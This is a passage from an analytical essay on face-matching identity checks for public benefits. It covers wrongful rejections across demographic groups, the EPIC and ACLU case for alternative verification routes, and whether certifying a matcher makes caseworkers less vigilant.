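The second attempt removed over 40 times as many wrongful rejections as the repair to the matcher, and human review removed 25 times as many as the repair. Both also widened the relative gap between the groups. Group B's members were 1.8 times as likely as group A's to be rejected after the repair, and 2.6 times as likely after the second attempt and human review. A deployer that adds a fallback route has to check who manages to use it.

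The repair helps even less if the fallback routes already exist, because they would have let most of the 1,000 people through anyway. Without the repair, 9,900 people in group B would have been rejected at the end, instead of 9,570. The repair therefore saves 330 people from final rejection and spares the other 670 a second attempt or a call.

Auditing the matcher could matter much more with other numbers. If the matcher had stopped 6% of group B, reducing that to 0.5% would have helped 11,000 people on the first attempt. The published results of the study by Fatima and colleagues do not separate the steps, so they do not show which situation is closer to the truth. An audit of the whole product could also lead to better camera instructions. If these cut group B's rejections at the selfie and liveness step from 5% to 3%, 4,000 more people would pass that step.

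The example leaves out impostors, who also get a second attempt and can book a video call. Two attempts at most double an impostor's chance of a false match, which is acceptable if the chance is 1 in 10,000 but less so if it is 1 in 72, the rate NIST measured for one group. Fixing the matcher may therefore be worth the money for security even when it lets few additional legitimate users through.

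### The case for alternatives whatever the accuracy

Some critics would object to the example because everyone has to begin with a selfie. Two US civil liberties groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), made this case to NIST when it was revising its identity guidelines. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the American Civil Liberties* (2023), they asked NIST to require services to offer several ways of proving identity. The draft only recommended this.

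Much of EPIC and the ACLU's argument would hold even if face matching never failed. Some people have no smartphone with a camera, no reliable internet connection or little experience with such apps. Collecting face data also creates records that criminals can steal and governments can use for surveillance. And as AI makes fakes easier to produce, vendors have to keep adding checks, each of which can shut out more legitimate users. The two groups prefer checks that keep biometric data on the user's own device, with good in-person or live help for people who need it.

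They also criticise NIST's limits of 1 in 10,000 for false matches and 1 in 100 for false non-matches as "lopsided" in favour of security. The description is fair, but it doesn't show that the limits are wrong, because the right balance depends on what the check protects. A fishing licence needs less security than a tax refund.

Their evidence on bias in liveness checks is weaker. They report that migrants and aid workers found more failures for Black and Indigenous faces in CBP One, a US government app for asylum seekers, especially in poor light. Such reports are a good reason to run a test, but they don't show whether the failures came from the liveness check, the phone, the lighting or the rest of the app. The app used iProov's technology, but the public entry for iProov's FIDO certificate has no results by skin tone, so it can't be used to check the reports.

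The main reply to EPIC and the ACLU is that the alternatives also exclude people or admit fraud, and some of the evidence comes from their own comments. When US states adopted the identity service ID.me for unemployment claims during the pandemic, people rejected by the automated check waited hours in online queues to speak to a trusted referee. An office visit is hard for someone who lives far away, has a disability or cannot take time off work. Checks based on personal details are easy to defeat because criminals already have the details. EPIC and the ACLU point out that the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax alone exposed the Social Security numbers of more than 145 million Americans.

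This reply shows that no single alternative can replace the selfie, but it is a weaker argument against offering a choice. Suppose that 15% of applicants cannot use the app and 20% cannot reach an office. If the two problems are unrelated, only 3% can do neither. If people without a good phone also tend to live far from an office, the figure could be as high as 15%. A deployer therefore needs routes that fail for different reasons, such as an office, a home visit and a local organisation that can vouch for people.

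Offering a choice of ways to verify identity weakens security, because an impostor will pick the easiest one. If the app stops 999 impostors in 1,000 and the video call stops 980, fraudsters will soon learn to book calls, where deepfakes can also work. EPIC and the ACLU suggest aiming fraud controls at large-scale attacks. That would help, since a gang can submit thousands of online applications but cannot easily send thousands of people to an office. An agency could also accept weaker evidence for a small first payment and ask for more evidence before paying the rest.

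The final NIST guidelines partly addressed the two groups' concerns, but a vendor can still meet the limits on face matching even if its customers give rejected users very little human help.

### Whether a certificate discourages review and complaints

A certificate could make that help worse. A manager may decide that a certified app needs fewer reviewers, a caseworker may assume the app was right, and a rejected applicant may think it pointless to complain. In the example, the repair saved 330 people from final rejection, while reviewers rescued 25,110. If the agency let the number of successful reviews fall by 1.3% because the matcher had passed, as many people would end up rejected as before the audit.

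No study appears to have tested whether this happens with identity checks. The closest evidence is the experiment on identifying bacteria, in which certification made people slightly less vigilant, and research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in New York after a face search suggested him as a suspect. The victim then picked him out of a photo lineup, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Under police rules, the match was only a lead that needed further evidence, but the rules did not prevent the mistake.

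According to the FTC, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did not warn staff that its face recognition system could produce false alerts, and had no procedure for tracking them. Employees followed, searched and expelled customers because of false matches. Both cases involved searches for suspects, where the danger is a false match. For a caseworker reviewing a failed selfie, the danger is a false rejection, and the caseworker may behave differently. The cases show that people can trust a system too much, but neither involved a certificate, so they don't show that certification causes this.

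Even careful reviewers will not remove all the differences between groups. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports an experiment in which 545 people and several face recognition systems answered the same questions. The commercial systems were so accurate that the experiment could not measure any major disparity in them. Where it did find bias in software, the bias was about as large as in people. Reviewers can do more good by asking for another document, or a reference from someone who knows the applicant, than by looking at the same two photos again.

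A certificate could also have the opposite effect if it includes the number of people the app wrongly rejects, because this gives caseworkers a reason to expect mistakes and applicants a figure to quote in a complaint. Raji and colleagues warned in 2020 against proposed laws that treated audits as proof that face recognition was safe to use. Their warning applies more to a certificate that shows only a pass than to one that also shows the remaining errors.

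The benefits agency could cheaply test whether the certificate affects how caseworkers review rejections. It could give them past rejections that it has since confirmed were correct or wrongful. It would tell a random third of the caseworkers that the app is certified, show another third its error rates for each group, and give the rest no information about its accuracy. If the caseworkers told about the certificate overturned fewer wrongful rejections than the others, the agency should remove the certificate from its caseworkers' screens.
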